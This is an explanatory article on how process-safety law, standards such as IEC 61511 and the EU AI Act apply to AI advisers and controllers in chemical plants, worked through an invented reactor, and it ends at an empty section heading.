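# Building safety regulations and ethical limits into AI for industrial process safety

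## How a chemical plant is kept safe and where AI enters

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials, such as refineries, chemical works and gas plants. It differs from ordinary workplace safety (falls, cuts, vehicle accidents) mainly in scale, since one failure can kill many people at once, including some outside the site. Companies run these plants under safety laws, engineering standards and judgements about how much risk is acceptable. Some AI systems have begun to advise the people in the control room, and others to adjust the controls themselves. Regulations and ethical limits are built into such a system as conditions it must meet before it changes anything in the plant. Most of these conditions refer to limits and equipment that existed long before the AI.

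Engineers distinguish a hazard from a risk. The OECD's guiding principles on chemical accidents define a hazard as an inherent property of a substance, energy source or situation that could cause harm, and risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. A tank of chlorine is a hazard anywhere, but the risk it poses depends on the safeguards and distance between it and the people nearby.

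### An invented reactor

The worked examples use one invented plant. Liquid feed flows continuously into a stirred tank, where it reacts and gives off heat. Cooling water in a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. One pump supplies the water, and there is a spare. The reactor normally runs at 350 K (77 °C), and an alarm sounds at 360 K. The operating limit is 368 K, and nobody may choose to run the reactor above it. At 370 K, a trip shuts off the feed and opens an emergency cooling supply.

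The margins are smaller than they look because reaction rates climb steeply with temperature. If the activation energy is 80 kJ/mol, a moderate value, the same mixture releases heat about 4.4 times as fast at 370 K as at 350 K. Heat removal rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant. With cooling water at 320 K and the valve unchanged, that difference grows from 30 K to 50 K, so heat removal increases by a factor of only 1.7. Past some temperature, the reactor heats itself faster than the jacket can cool it, which chemists call a runaway.

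*Control systems*, undated and fairly old guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats heat-releasing reactions as a special case because the loss of any single utility can start an accident. In one of its examples, a stirrer loses its blades. The shaft keeps turning, but the liquid stops mixing and cooling gets worse. HSE therefore recommends measuring the torque on the shaft rather than its speed, and the flow of cooling water rather than whether the pump is on. The same advice applies to the data an AI system receives, because a model given only the shaft speed would have no evidence that the stirrer had failed.

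### The layers of protection

The basic process control system does the routine work. Each of its loops measures one quantity, compares it with a setpoint (the value the loop should hold) and moves a valve. The usual rule is

u = b + K(e + (1/T) ∫ e dt)

where u is the valve command, b its normal value, e the gap between setpoint and measurement, and K and T two tuning constants. If the invented reactor drifts to 352 K, the loop opens the cooling valve a little, and goes on opening it for as long as the error lasts. It can do nothing more once the valve is fully open. Larger plants add optimising software above the loops, which picks setpoints to save energy or raise output.

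At 360 K the alarm sounds. This gives the operator time to work out what is happening and act, but the alarm itself doesn't change anything in the plant. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator will fail to take the right action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant might claim a failure rate as low as one in a hundred, but no lower.

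If the temperature still reaches 370 K, the safety instrumented system takes over. It consists of separate sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state. Its protective actions are called interlocks or trips, and they usually latch, meaning they stay on until they are reset. In the simulated chemical plant that *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses to test AI operators, an interlock cuts a reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 K. It stays on until the temperature has fallen below 345 K and someone has requested a reset.

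Mechanical devices back up the trip. A relief valve or bursting disc opens under pressure, without software or electricity, and sends the contents somewhere less dangerous. Walls around the tanks (bunds) hold spilled liquid. The last layer is emergency response, which includes fire crews, evacuation and warnings to the neighbours. The OECD makes senior managers responsible for planning it for accidents up to the worst credible one.

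Engineers keep the protective layers separate from the control system because the control system is itself a common cause of trouble. HSE does not let a plant claim a rate lower than one dangerous control failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. In assessing risk, it treats such a failure as part of how an accident starts and never counts the control system as a defence against that accident. One of the faults in the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated makes the control system's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low. The control loop, set to 3.0 bar, would then hold the reading at 3.0 while the true pressure rose toward 4.2. The interlock, set to 4.0 bar, works from the true pressure, so it can still trip. If it shared the control system's sensor, it would not trip, because it would get the same low reading.

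Separation is just as useful when the faulty component is an AI system. In that simulation, the AI agents cannot change a trip threshold or block a trip, and the protective logic overrides any command they send. This protects the logic well, but not the equipment that has to act on it. A vent can stick when a trip should open it, and HSE notes that valves and other final elements are often the least reliable part of the chain.

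### Finding the hazards and sizing the protection

A team of engineers and operators works out which layers a plant needs through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which safety law in many countries requires in some form. The team goes through the plant drawing one section at a time and combines short guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse") with quantities such as flow and temperature. For the cooling jacket, "no flow" is an obvious combination. The team records what could cause each problem, what would follow and what safeguards already exist. The study misses any cause that nobody on the team thinks of.

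Layer of protection analysis then puts rough numbers on the worst findings. The analyst takes the yearly frequency of the starting event and multiplies it by the probability that each independent layer fails when called on:

accident frequency = starting frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

Say the reactor loses cooling once in five years (0.2 a year), the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. Without a trip, the vessel would rupture with a frequency of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year. If the company tolerates one in a million a year, the trip has to cut the frequency by a factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in 200 demands. That figure determines its safety integrity level (SIL), the grade that international standards give to a protective function. For functions that a plant seldom calls on, the grades are:

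| Level | Probability of failure when called on | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The reactor needs a SIL 2 trip. This example is invented, and the figures in real analyses are often accurate only to within a factor of ten, but the arithmetic shows two ways an AI system can do harm without interacting with the trip.

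An AI system can raise the starting frequency. An optimiser that runs the reactor hotter to gain yield, and so doubles the number of cooling upsets to 0.4 a year, also doubles the frequency of rupture, even if every protective device works as designed. HSE warns against this in ordinary control systems, whose failures must not trigger the protective system more often than its designers expected. An AI system can also break the independence that the multiplication depends on. If the control loop, the alarm and the AI adviser all read the same thermometer, one drifting thermometer disables all three at once, and the calculation can no longer include the operator's factor of ten.

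### The abnormal situation

Most upsets do not lead to a trip. According to *Spotlight on Safety* (2018), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), automatic control typically corrects them, and the operations team steps in when it cannot. Engineers call the second case an abnormal situation, which AIChE's glossary entry *Abnormal situation* defines as a disturbance "with which the basic process control system of the process cannot cope". The ASM Consortium, an industry group that works on the problem, has a definition, reproduced in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, which adds that a human has to intervene. Operators try to return the process to normal before the shutdown systems engage.

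In the invented reactor, the cooling-water flow might begin to fall. The loop opens its valve fully, but the temperature keeps rising. At 360 K the alarm sounds. If the temperature then rises by 1 K a minute, the operator has eight minutes before the operating limit and ten before the trip. If the pump is failing, the spare will fix the problem. If a strainer is blocked, the spare may not help and the operator should cut the feed. Or the flow meter may be wrong and the real cause may be a richer feed. The loop cannot distinguish these causes or start a pump.

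Relying on the trip alone is sometimes right, but trips interrupt production and carry some danger. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that process-safety incidents concentrate in shutdowns and the startups that follow them. Trips would also be frequent if nobody acted in time. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios with no intervention above the control loops, and the plant stopped in 18 of them. They chose difficult faults, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often real plants would trip.

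Developers want AI to handle disturbances that the control loops cannot correct but that are not severe enough to trip the plant. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested this idea on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that control researchers have long used as a benchmark. He placed a general-purpose language model above the control loops and below the safety system. The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective control functions that engineers had already designed, run approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown, but it could not move a valve directly. Over 39 runs, the plant tripped 15 times with the basic loops alone and never with the best-performing model configurations.

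That score is impressive, but a simple table of scripted rules, using the same plant summary, also kept the plant running. The benchmark already included the remedies, which only had to be switched on. The language model was clearly better at naming the cause. Alhazmi's main configuration got it right in all 15 dangerous cases, compared with 2 for the rule table. A correct diagnosis should matter more where no ready-made remedy exists, but the benchmark contains no such case, and Alhazmi did not compare the results with those of human operators.

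### Learned controllers and language-model agents

Two quite different kinds of software are called AI here. One is a learned controller, which takes in measurements and outputs a valve position or a new setpoint every few seconds or minutes. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards those that score well. Aramco runs such controllers in a live Saudi gas plant with the existing interlocks left in place, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*.

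A language-model agent works mostly in text. It can take in alarm lists, operating procedures and a summary of trends, then return a diagnosis and a proposed action at the pace of an operator's decisions rather than a control loop's. This breadth is useful because abnormal situations can seldom be described by numbers alone. However, the agent can produce plausible falsehoods, and its designers usually build in some randomness, so the same inputs may produce different answers. A learned controller has narrower weaknesses: it may perform badly in conditions unlike those of its training, and it does not explain why it moved a valve.

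The official advice is much more cautious about language models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with security agencies from six other countries and two US partners. The document places predictive machine learning in the layers close to the equipment and language models mostly in the business networks, working on exported data. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The agents in the two simulation studies are much closer to the process than that. Neither study gives them control of the trip, so one can argue that they make operating decisions, not safety decisions, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the temperature is 365 K and rising. HSE's older guidance describes learning systems in direct control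 as novel and calls for a separate risk assessment for them.

### Three levels of authority

The harm a wrong answer can do depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do with it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that language models propose to industrial operators, sets out three levels of authority. These levels fit learned controllers just as well.

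At the advisory level, the system may explain, rank problems, recommend checks and suggest calling someone more senior. With the invented reactor at 360 K, it might point out that the cooling valve is fully open but the flow is low, and recommend checking the pump. Live plants already use systems like this. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, runs models at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports the company's claim that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got the model's dashboard. Judging by BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, Honeywell's assistant for refinery control rooms, which warns of trouble before the alarm sounds, also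 belongs at this level.

At the supervised level, the system proposes a specific, bounded action, such as cutting the feed from 100% to 80% once the operator has confirmed the flow reading, and a person approves it. At the constrained autonomous level, the system acts without approval for each action, but it has only a fixed list of actions and a fixed range for each. For example, it might be able to move the reactor's feed anywhere between 70% and 100% but have no command for the trip, the alarm settings or the emergency cooling.

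An AI system's authority can shrink during an incident. If the reactor's thermometer becomes suspect, a system that could change the feed a minute earlier may have to go back to only giving advice. Model output stating that the emergency requires more authority is not grounds for granting it. Misra and colleagues count an action that exceeds the system's authority as a failure, even if it would have worked. They also count holding, verifying and escalating as proper actions, which matters because a system might otherwise always favor intervening over waiting.

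*Bots and Brains*, a consultant's slide deck by Craig, uses a different scale, with four steps from manual control to high automation, graded by how much work the person still does. Permission is a more useful measure for a safety case because a checking program can compare a proposed action with a list of permissions but cannot easily measure how involved the operator is. Even an AI with the lowest level of permission, which only advises the operator, carries risk. The plant's risk calculation assumes the operator fails one time in ten, and bad advice at 360 K can raise that rate as easily as good advice can lower it.

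## What safety law and standards demand of an AI system in a plant

The main process-safety laws of the United States, the European Union and Britain do not mention AI. They place duties on the company that runs the plant, covering all the equipment, software and procedures it uses. These duties therefore apply to an AI adviser or controller, although officials wrote the rules with pumps, valves and people in mind. Many of the rules work well enough for AI, but it is harder to apply those that depend on a replacement component behaving like the old one, or on an engineer being able to write down how a control program reaches its decisions.

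### The American rule, element by element

In the United States the main rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992. The wording in force in August 2026 is in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* on eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The rule covers any process with a threshold quantity of a listed chemical (1,500 pounds for chlorine) and most processes with 10,000 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes, of flammable gas or liquid. Suppose the invented reactor holds that much.

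The employer first has to compile written information about the process, including safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them. The reactor's 368 K limit and its 370 K trip both belong in this file. An AI system should take its limits from the current version, because the employer must revise the file whenever a change to the plant affects its contents, but may well forget to update a number that an engineer typed into the AI's instructions last year.

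The rule also requires written operating procedures for every phase from first startup to emergency shutdown. For the operating limits, they must give the consequences of a deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it. This requirement is the closest the rule comes to regulating what an adviser recommends. For example, a reactor's procedure for high temperature may be to check the cooling flow, start the spare pump and then cut the feed. An assistant that recommends adding cold solvent departs from that procedure. Even if the chemistry is sound, nobody has analysed how the extra liquid would affect the tank level, and the operator has no approved basis for adding it.

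The procedures must state when emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators". A program can recommend a shutdown, and a trip can start one before an operator does, but the wording does not appear to allow an AI system to be named as the responsible party. Employers must also certify every year that the procedures are current and match actual practice. If operators have come to rely on an AI assistant to diagnose upsets, a procedure that omits the assistant is out of date.

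Under Appendix C to the rule, which is non-binding guidance, instructions for computerised control also need to describe the software's logic, since operators may not otherwise be able to see it. An engineer can do this for a control loop or a table of rules, but no one can do it in the same sense for a neural network. The nearest substitute is a description of the model's inputs, its permitted outputs, the cases where testers found it wrong and what happens when it stops working.

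The hazard analysis must consider how engineering and administrative controls might fail, as well as human factors. An AI system falls under both because it can fail like any control and it changes what the operator looks at. HAZOP guide words can describe its failures, such as no advice, late advice, or advice about the wrong pump. The rule requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method of analysis. It does not require anyone who understands machine learning, and a team without such a person will probably miss causes that a specialist would identify. The employer must also revisit the analysis at least every five years. That interval suits a distillation column, but a vendor may replace a language model several times a year.

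The training requirement applies to employees, and a model can't replace a trained employee. Everyone who operates the process must learn its hazards and procedures, with a refresher at least every three years, and the employer must record how it checked that each person understood. If the procedures include an AI assistant, the training must cover what the assistant can't do. The rule also requires the employer to test controls, sensors, alarms and interlocks and to document each test, identifying the equipment by serial number or an equivalent. For a learned controller, the equivalent is the exact version of the model. It is debatable whether a purely advisory system counts as one of the "controls".

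Management of change, the required review before an alteration, applies to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Under Appendix C, operators may move freely within the established limits but need review and approval before running outside them. An optimiser can therefore shift the reactor between, say, 345 K and 355 K without review if the approved range allows it, but it may not go beyond that range, to 372 K for example, on the basis of its own data. A controller that keeps learning while the plant runs is harder to classify, because it alters itself without anyone proposing a change. The company can either freeze the model between reviews, which is much easier to defend, or get approval for the learning process together with fixed bounds on what it may alter.

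### Good engineering practice and the second American rule

The OSHA rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). The rule does not list these practices, but its Appendix C refers to codes from bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and to technical reports from engineering societies. The requirement can therefore change with engineering practice without an amendment to the rule. In a 2000 letter, for example, OSHA accepted the American standard for safety instrumented systems as good practice for that equipment.

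Some guidance for AI exists, but an inspector would struggle to call any of it generally accepted yet. Appendix C advises that where a design departs from the usual codes, the employer must document that the design suits its purpose. An AI system is in much the same position, so the company has to show for itself that the system is suitable.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme, the Risk Management Program, to protect people and the environment outside the plant. It covers about 11,500 facilities, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. The agency expanded the program in 2024 and now wants to undo much of that expansion. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, justifies the cuts by citing duplication with the OSHA rule and a lack of specific data showing that the provisions reduce accidents. The agency estimates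 savings of roughly $235 million to $242 million a year.

The gap analysis is probably the most important item for AI. The 2024 rule makes plants in the programme's strictest tier compare the codes they were built to with the latest versions. A new AI standard would therefore reach existing plants at their next hazard analysis, if it applied to their equipment. EPA proposes to drop the gap analysis and the duty to explain why a plant declined its recommendations. It would also drop the 2024 provisions on backup power for monitoring equipment and on employees' authority to stop work. Operators would lose a federal right to stop work that seems well suited to cases where they believe a controller is driving the reactor towards danger. The requirement to keep process safety information up to date would stay, as would the Clean Air Act's general duty to prevent accidental releases.

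The EPA's proposed revisions are not yet final. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's note of 7 August, reports that the comment period has closed and that a final rule is expected later in the year. Until then the 2024 rule remains in effect, and some of its main compliance dates fall on 10 May 2027. Several states and industry groups have challenged the 2024 rule in court (Beveridge & Diamond, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). Plant operators planning an AI project now can't be sure which version will apply when the system starts up, but their OSHA duties are the same either way.

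### Goals and safety reports in Europe and Britain

European law sets the result that operators (the companies, not the control-room staff) must achieve. The Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical works in 1976, requires them to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. They must be able to prove to the authorities that they have done so. Sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances must also submit a safety report describing the plant, the accidents that could happen, the protective measures and the management system behind them. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) brought the directive into British law and remained in force after Britain left the EU.

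| | 29 CFR 1910.119 | Seveso III and COMAH |
|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Carry out listed tasks, such as hazard analysis and written procedures | Take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents |
| Main record | Files that the employer keeps and auditors check | Safety report to the authority, for higher-hazard sites |
| Regular review | Hazard analysis every five years, audit every three | Safety report at least every five years |
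| Major change | Internal review before the change | Report reviewed and authority informed before the change |

The two laws overlap. The OSHA rule also leaves the actual temperature limits and safeguards to the employer, and Seveso III also requires a management system with procedures for change. The practical difference is that a European company has to argue to an authority, which can stop the plant, that its accident scenarios remain under control with the AI in place. If a new optimiser makes the invented reactor lose cooling more often than its safety report assumes, the report is wrong even if the procedures and training records are perfect. The company should check for this before it switches the optimiser on.

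Britain's regulator, HSE, says explicitly that the goal-setting law that grew out of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers AI, as it does any other workplace technology. Companies must assess the risk from any AI that affects health and safety, including the threat of hacking, and reduce that risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a test close to ALARP. HSE has no separate licence or approval for AI in a chemical plant. It says it wants AI risk to stop being novel, so that companies manage it like any other risk.

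There is still little detail on how the law applies to AI. HSE plans to publish new guidance during 2026/27. It has examined AI in process safety with support from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and plans to study how handing mental work to software affects people in major-hazard industries. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE survey of about 250 cases of AI in development or use. Control of equipment and process plant was one of the four main areas. The survey is a starting point, but it doesn't establish how much testing is enough. Goal-setting law can apply to a new technology before parliament legislates for it, but a company that adopts the technology early has to judge for itself what a court would later consider sufficient.

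### Why most AI stays outside the safety instrumented system

The most demanding technical requirements come from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Neither is law, but regulators treat them as the benchmark for automatic shutdowns (trips).

IEC 61511 requires the safety instrumented system to be separate from the control system, at least enough that a control failure cannot compromise protection. An AI system that runs on the control network, reads the control sensors and sends setpoints to the control loops belongs on the control side. The standard also calls for a security assessment of the safety system. A data link that lets an AI write to the trip logic would be hard to justify in that assessment, but a one-way, read-only link is much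 easier to accept.

Under the standard, a company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective function in the control system. To claim more, it has to build the function as a safety instrumented function. Even if a vendor shows that its AI assistant catches 99% of cooling failures in simulation, the owner of the reactor cannot multiply the accident frequency by 0.01 and replace the SIL 2 trip with a SIL 1 device. The owner probably cannot claim any separate reduction for the assistant either, since it works through the same operator and alarm that the calculation has already counted.

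A company could in theory put the AI inside the safety system, but then it would have to prove the required reliability. The reactor's trip may fail at most once in 200 demands. For a device that either works or fails at random, elementary statistics gives the number of tests in a row, all successful, that would show this with 95% confidence:

(1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 600

At the rates assumed earlier, the trip faces a real demand about once in 50 years, so collecting 600 would take 30,000 years. A simulator can produce 600 in an afternoon, but they count only if they resemble real upsets, including those nobody has thought of. After the model is retrained, the old tests provide little evidence about it, and a new set of 600 is needed.

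Engineers certify ordinary trips without waiting for 600 emergencies. They use components with known failure rates, supported by certification or long records in similar service. They keep the logic simple enough to check in full against a written specification ("if two of three sensors read above 370 K, close the feed valve"), and they test the installed equipment at fixed intervals. A neural network's logic can't be checked in full this way. Its hardware may have a known failure rate, but its dangerous errors are built into the trained model and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Reading the model's millions of numerical weights doesn't reveal where those errors are.

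The standards don't ban AI outright. A table of techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, but that entry covers only software that chooses how to recover from a fault, and developers may depart from the table if they can justify it. The main obstacle is producing the evidence the standards require. For most plants this effort makes little sense, since a temperature switch does the job for a small fraction of the cost. AI is easier to justify where no simple measurement exists, such as spotting a gas cloud on camera, and there it can add a warning without replacing the certified detectors.

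### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024 by ISO and the IEC, addresses this gap. It distinguishes three ways AI can relate to a safety function. The AI can be part of the safety function, as with a neural network that decides when to trip the reactor. It can control equipment while conventional protection keeps that equipment safe, as with an optimiser running under the existing 370 K trip. Or engineers can use it to develop a safety function, for instance to draft the trip logic or propose test cases, and it may then have no connection to the running plant.

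An optimiser under a conventional trip is the arrangement that current plants can most easily defend, and it matches recent live installations and simulation studies. But the report has a category for AI that isn't part of a safety function and can still affect one indirectly, such as an optimiser that doubles the number of cooling upsets. AI that helps in design carries a subtler risk. If a language model drafts the trip logic and leaves out a condition, the finished system will contain a conventional fault. The protection is the same checking that a human draft would get, done by someone who doesn't assume the draft is right.

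The report also sorts AI technologies by how well existing methods can assure their safety. Some are simple enough for the current functional safety standards. Others don't fit those standards fully, but developers can identify the properties that matter and find methods to check them. For the rest, no adequate method is known. A small fitted model with three inputs might belong in the first group. A large language model that advises on open-ended text questions looks much closer to the third, though the classification also depends on how the technology is used.

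TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but, unlike IEC 61511, sets no requirements for a company to comply with. The planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to supply requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. The series is still in draft. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and at that stage national bodies send comments and the text can still change substantially. A purchaser who writes "must comply with TS 22440" into a contract today is committing the supplier to requirements that may change.

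DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has published voluntary guidance that plants can use in the meantime. Its 2023 recommended practice, RP-0671, covers assurance of systems that contain AI, and a companion document, RP-0510, covers data-driven models. The guidance recommends making specific claims about the system, such as "the assistant never recommends a feed rate above the approved maximum", and attaching evidence to each. Assurance continues after installation because the plant and its data change over time. This approach fits how operators already make their case in European safety reports. Following the guidance doesn't give the AI a safety integrity level, and a DNV certificate wouldn't bind a regulator.

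### Whether the EU AI Act reaches a chemical plant

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight and an assessment before sale, on "high-risk" systems. Under the Act as passed, software that runs a chemical reactor usually isn't classed as high-risk.

A system can be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list chemical production, though some parts of a chemical site could still qualify, such as a power station that feeds the public grid. It also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. An assistant that scores how quickly each operator responds to alarms could therefore be high-risk, even if its only other function, advising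 on the reactor, would not make it so.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. These laws include those on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, but not Seveso III, which regulates sites rather than products.

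The test gives a different answer for each of the three AI systems in the invented reactor. An AI device sold to protect the vessel against overpressure would very likely be high-risk, since pressure-equipment law requires outside assessment of most such devices. The operator assistant isn't high-risk under this test, because it isn't a component of any regulated product. The optimiser is harder to classify. The Act counts as a safety component anything whose failure endangers people or property, which includes an optimiser that can overheat the reactor. But it also has to be a component of a regulated product, and the pressure-equipment directive excludes equipment that a user assembles on its own site, which is how companies build most large plants. It would be much harder to argue that the optimiser falls outside the test if it came already built into a reactor unit delivered on a skid.

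The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended text is the one to use when classifying a borderline system.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers pumps, compressors and stirrers but generally not a whole chemical plant. It requires outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. A compressor might need this assessment if a learned model decides when to stop it before it breaks. The wording fits a system that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether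 it covers a model that the maker trained once and then froze. An energy optimiser that does not affect the compressor's protective functions should fall outside this requirement.

### A vendor updates the model

Suppose the reactor's operators use an assistant that reads alarms and trends and recommends checks, but is not connected to the valves. The vendor replaces the assistant's language model with a newer one and sends a notice promising better reasoning. The screen looks the same.

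The company might claim that the OSHA rule exempts the new model as a replacement in kind, which the rule defines as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". A pump's specification gives its flow, pressure and materials, so a buyer can compare two pumps line by line. A specification for the assistant would have to define its behaviour, for instance what it must recommend at 360 K when the cooling valve is fully open and the flow is low. If the company never wrote one, it can't show that the exemption applies. Appendix C in the eCFR text also lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. The appendix isn't binding, but a company would find it awkward to explain to an inspector why it ignored the appendix.

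The sensible reading is that an update to the assistant needs review, and that the depth of the review should match the assistant's influence. There is a reasonable argument against this, since the assistant is neither process equipment nor a procedure, and companies don't run a safety review every time a search engine changes. That argument would be convincing for a tool that finds manuals, but it is much weaker once the operators' response to an alarm depends on the assistant, because an update then changes how the plant handles an upset. Appendix C allows a checklist and one authorised reviewer for minor, well-understood changes, such as correcting a typing error in the display, and suggests a full hazard evaluation for complex ones. A new underlying model needs more than the checklist because nobody yet understands how it differs from the old one.

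The rule lists five matters to address before any change:

| Required by the rule | What the file could hold for this update |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Old and new version numbers, the vendor's notes, the reason for updating |
| Effect on safety and health | Results of the same recorded upsets run through both versions, with every new error described |
| Changes to procedures | Each step that relies on the assistant, checked against the new version |
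| Time period | Date of the switch, length of any trial, how long the old version stays available |
| Authorisation | Who approved it, dated before the switch |

The tests deserve the most attention. A model's average score can hide a serious new error, because an update may fix ten trivial errors but introduce one serious one, such as relying on a stuck flow meter. The tests must also include enough upsets to detect an effect that matters. The reactor's trip only just meets the company's limit of one rupture per million years. If bad advice causes a failure in one additional upset per hundred, the operator's failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the rupture frequency rises to 1.1 per million years, which exceeds the limit. Ruling out an error rate of one in a hundred with 95% confidence requires about 300 test upsets without a harmful answer.

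An inspector would probably first ask which version of the model is running and whether it matches the one in the file. The inspector would then ask for the hazard analysis that considered the assistant's failure, the test results and the training records, because the rule requires affected employees to learn about a change before it takes effect. Appendix C recommends that auditors interview staff at all levels as well as read documents, so a complete file would not help much if the operators on shift didn't know that the model had changed.

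None of this is possible if the vendor can switch models without warning. The company needs a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of updates and allows a return to the old version. It also needs information from the vendor, because the rule obliges employers to give the hazard-analysis team whatever information it needs, regardless of trade secrets, though employers may require confidentiality agreements. That duty falls on the employer, so a vendor that refuses to explain its changes leaves its customer unable to comply.

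In Europe, the company would put the same update through the change procedures in its safety management system. It would have to review the safety report only if the update could significantly affect a major-accident hazard. That is unlikely if the system only gives advice, but a serious possibility if it sets the reactor's temperature. IEC 61511's rules for modifications apply only if the update affects the safety instrumented system, which this assistant cannot access.

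### Who remains liable

The company that runs the plant is legally responsible for process safety, with no exception for decisions that come from software. The OSHA rule assigns its duties to "the employer", apart from a few for contractors who work on or next to the process. A vendor that updates a model remotely is unlikely to count as one of these contractors. Seveso III and COMAH also place their duties on the operating company. HSE bases its approach to AI on the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it.

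British law is particularly strict. A company that HSE prosecutes for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Directors and managers can be personally guilty if the offence happened with their consent or through their neglect. Employees have a duty to take reasonable care, so a control-room operator who ignored an obvious danger because the assistant's output was reassuring could be prosecuted too. The case against that operator would be much weaker if the company had trained people to follow the assistant and given them no way to check it.

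Vendors can be liable alongside the company. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers defects introduced by updates the maker controls. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured worker or neighbour could claim compensation from the vendor without proving negligence, though they would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so if a bad update wrecks the reactor, its owner must rely on national law and the contract. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor must pay.

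## Turning written rules into conditions a computer can check

Nearly all duties in safety law are written for people. A program can enforce a duty on an AI system only after someone has rewritten it as a condition on data the program receives, such as measurements, times, equipment states, user roles and dated records. Some rules keep almost all their meaning when rewritten this way, but for others the program can check little more than whether a form is on file.

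### Which rules a program can check

| Type of rule | Example for the reactor | What a program can check | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | Never choose to run above 368 K | The reading against the limit | Whether 368 K is the right number |
| Precondition or step order | Confirm the cooling flow before cutting the feed | That a confirmation came first, and how long ago | Whether the operator really looked |
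| Permission by role | The optimiser may move the feed between 70% and 100% | Who is asking, for what, in which operating mode | Who should have the permission |
| Duty on the organisation | Give operators refresher training every three years | The date in the training record | Whether the operator understood |
| Open standard | Follow good engineering practice | The edition of a named code, the date of a review | The judgement itself |

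Duties on the organisation can still serve as conditions on what the AI system is allowed to do. For example, a site could restrict the system to an advisory role during any shift when the operator's refresher training is out of date.

"Good engineering practice" can't be written directly as a condition a computer can check. A site can instead record, in a form the computer can check, which engineering code a judgement relied on, which engineer decided that the code applied, and when someone must review the decision. Letting a language model decide case by case whether an action is good practice would produce a new interpretation for every process upset, and no engineer would have signed off on any of them.

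Even rules that are easy to code need numbers, and few of them are in the law. The figures in 29 CFR 1910.119 mostly determine which plants the rule covers and how often reviews and training are due. Employers set their own operating limits, so the 368 K limit comes from the site's hazard study. Limits also don't transfer between plants. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the trip thresholds in their simulated plant did not come from a formal hazard study and are not recommended settings for a real one.

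### One rule, from procedure to formula

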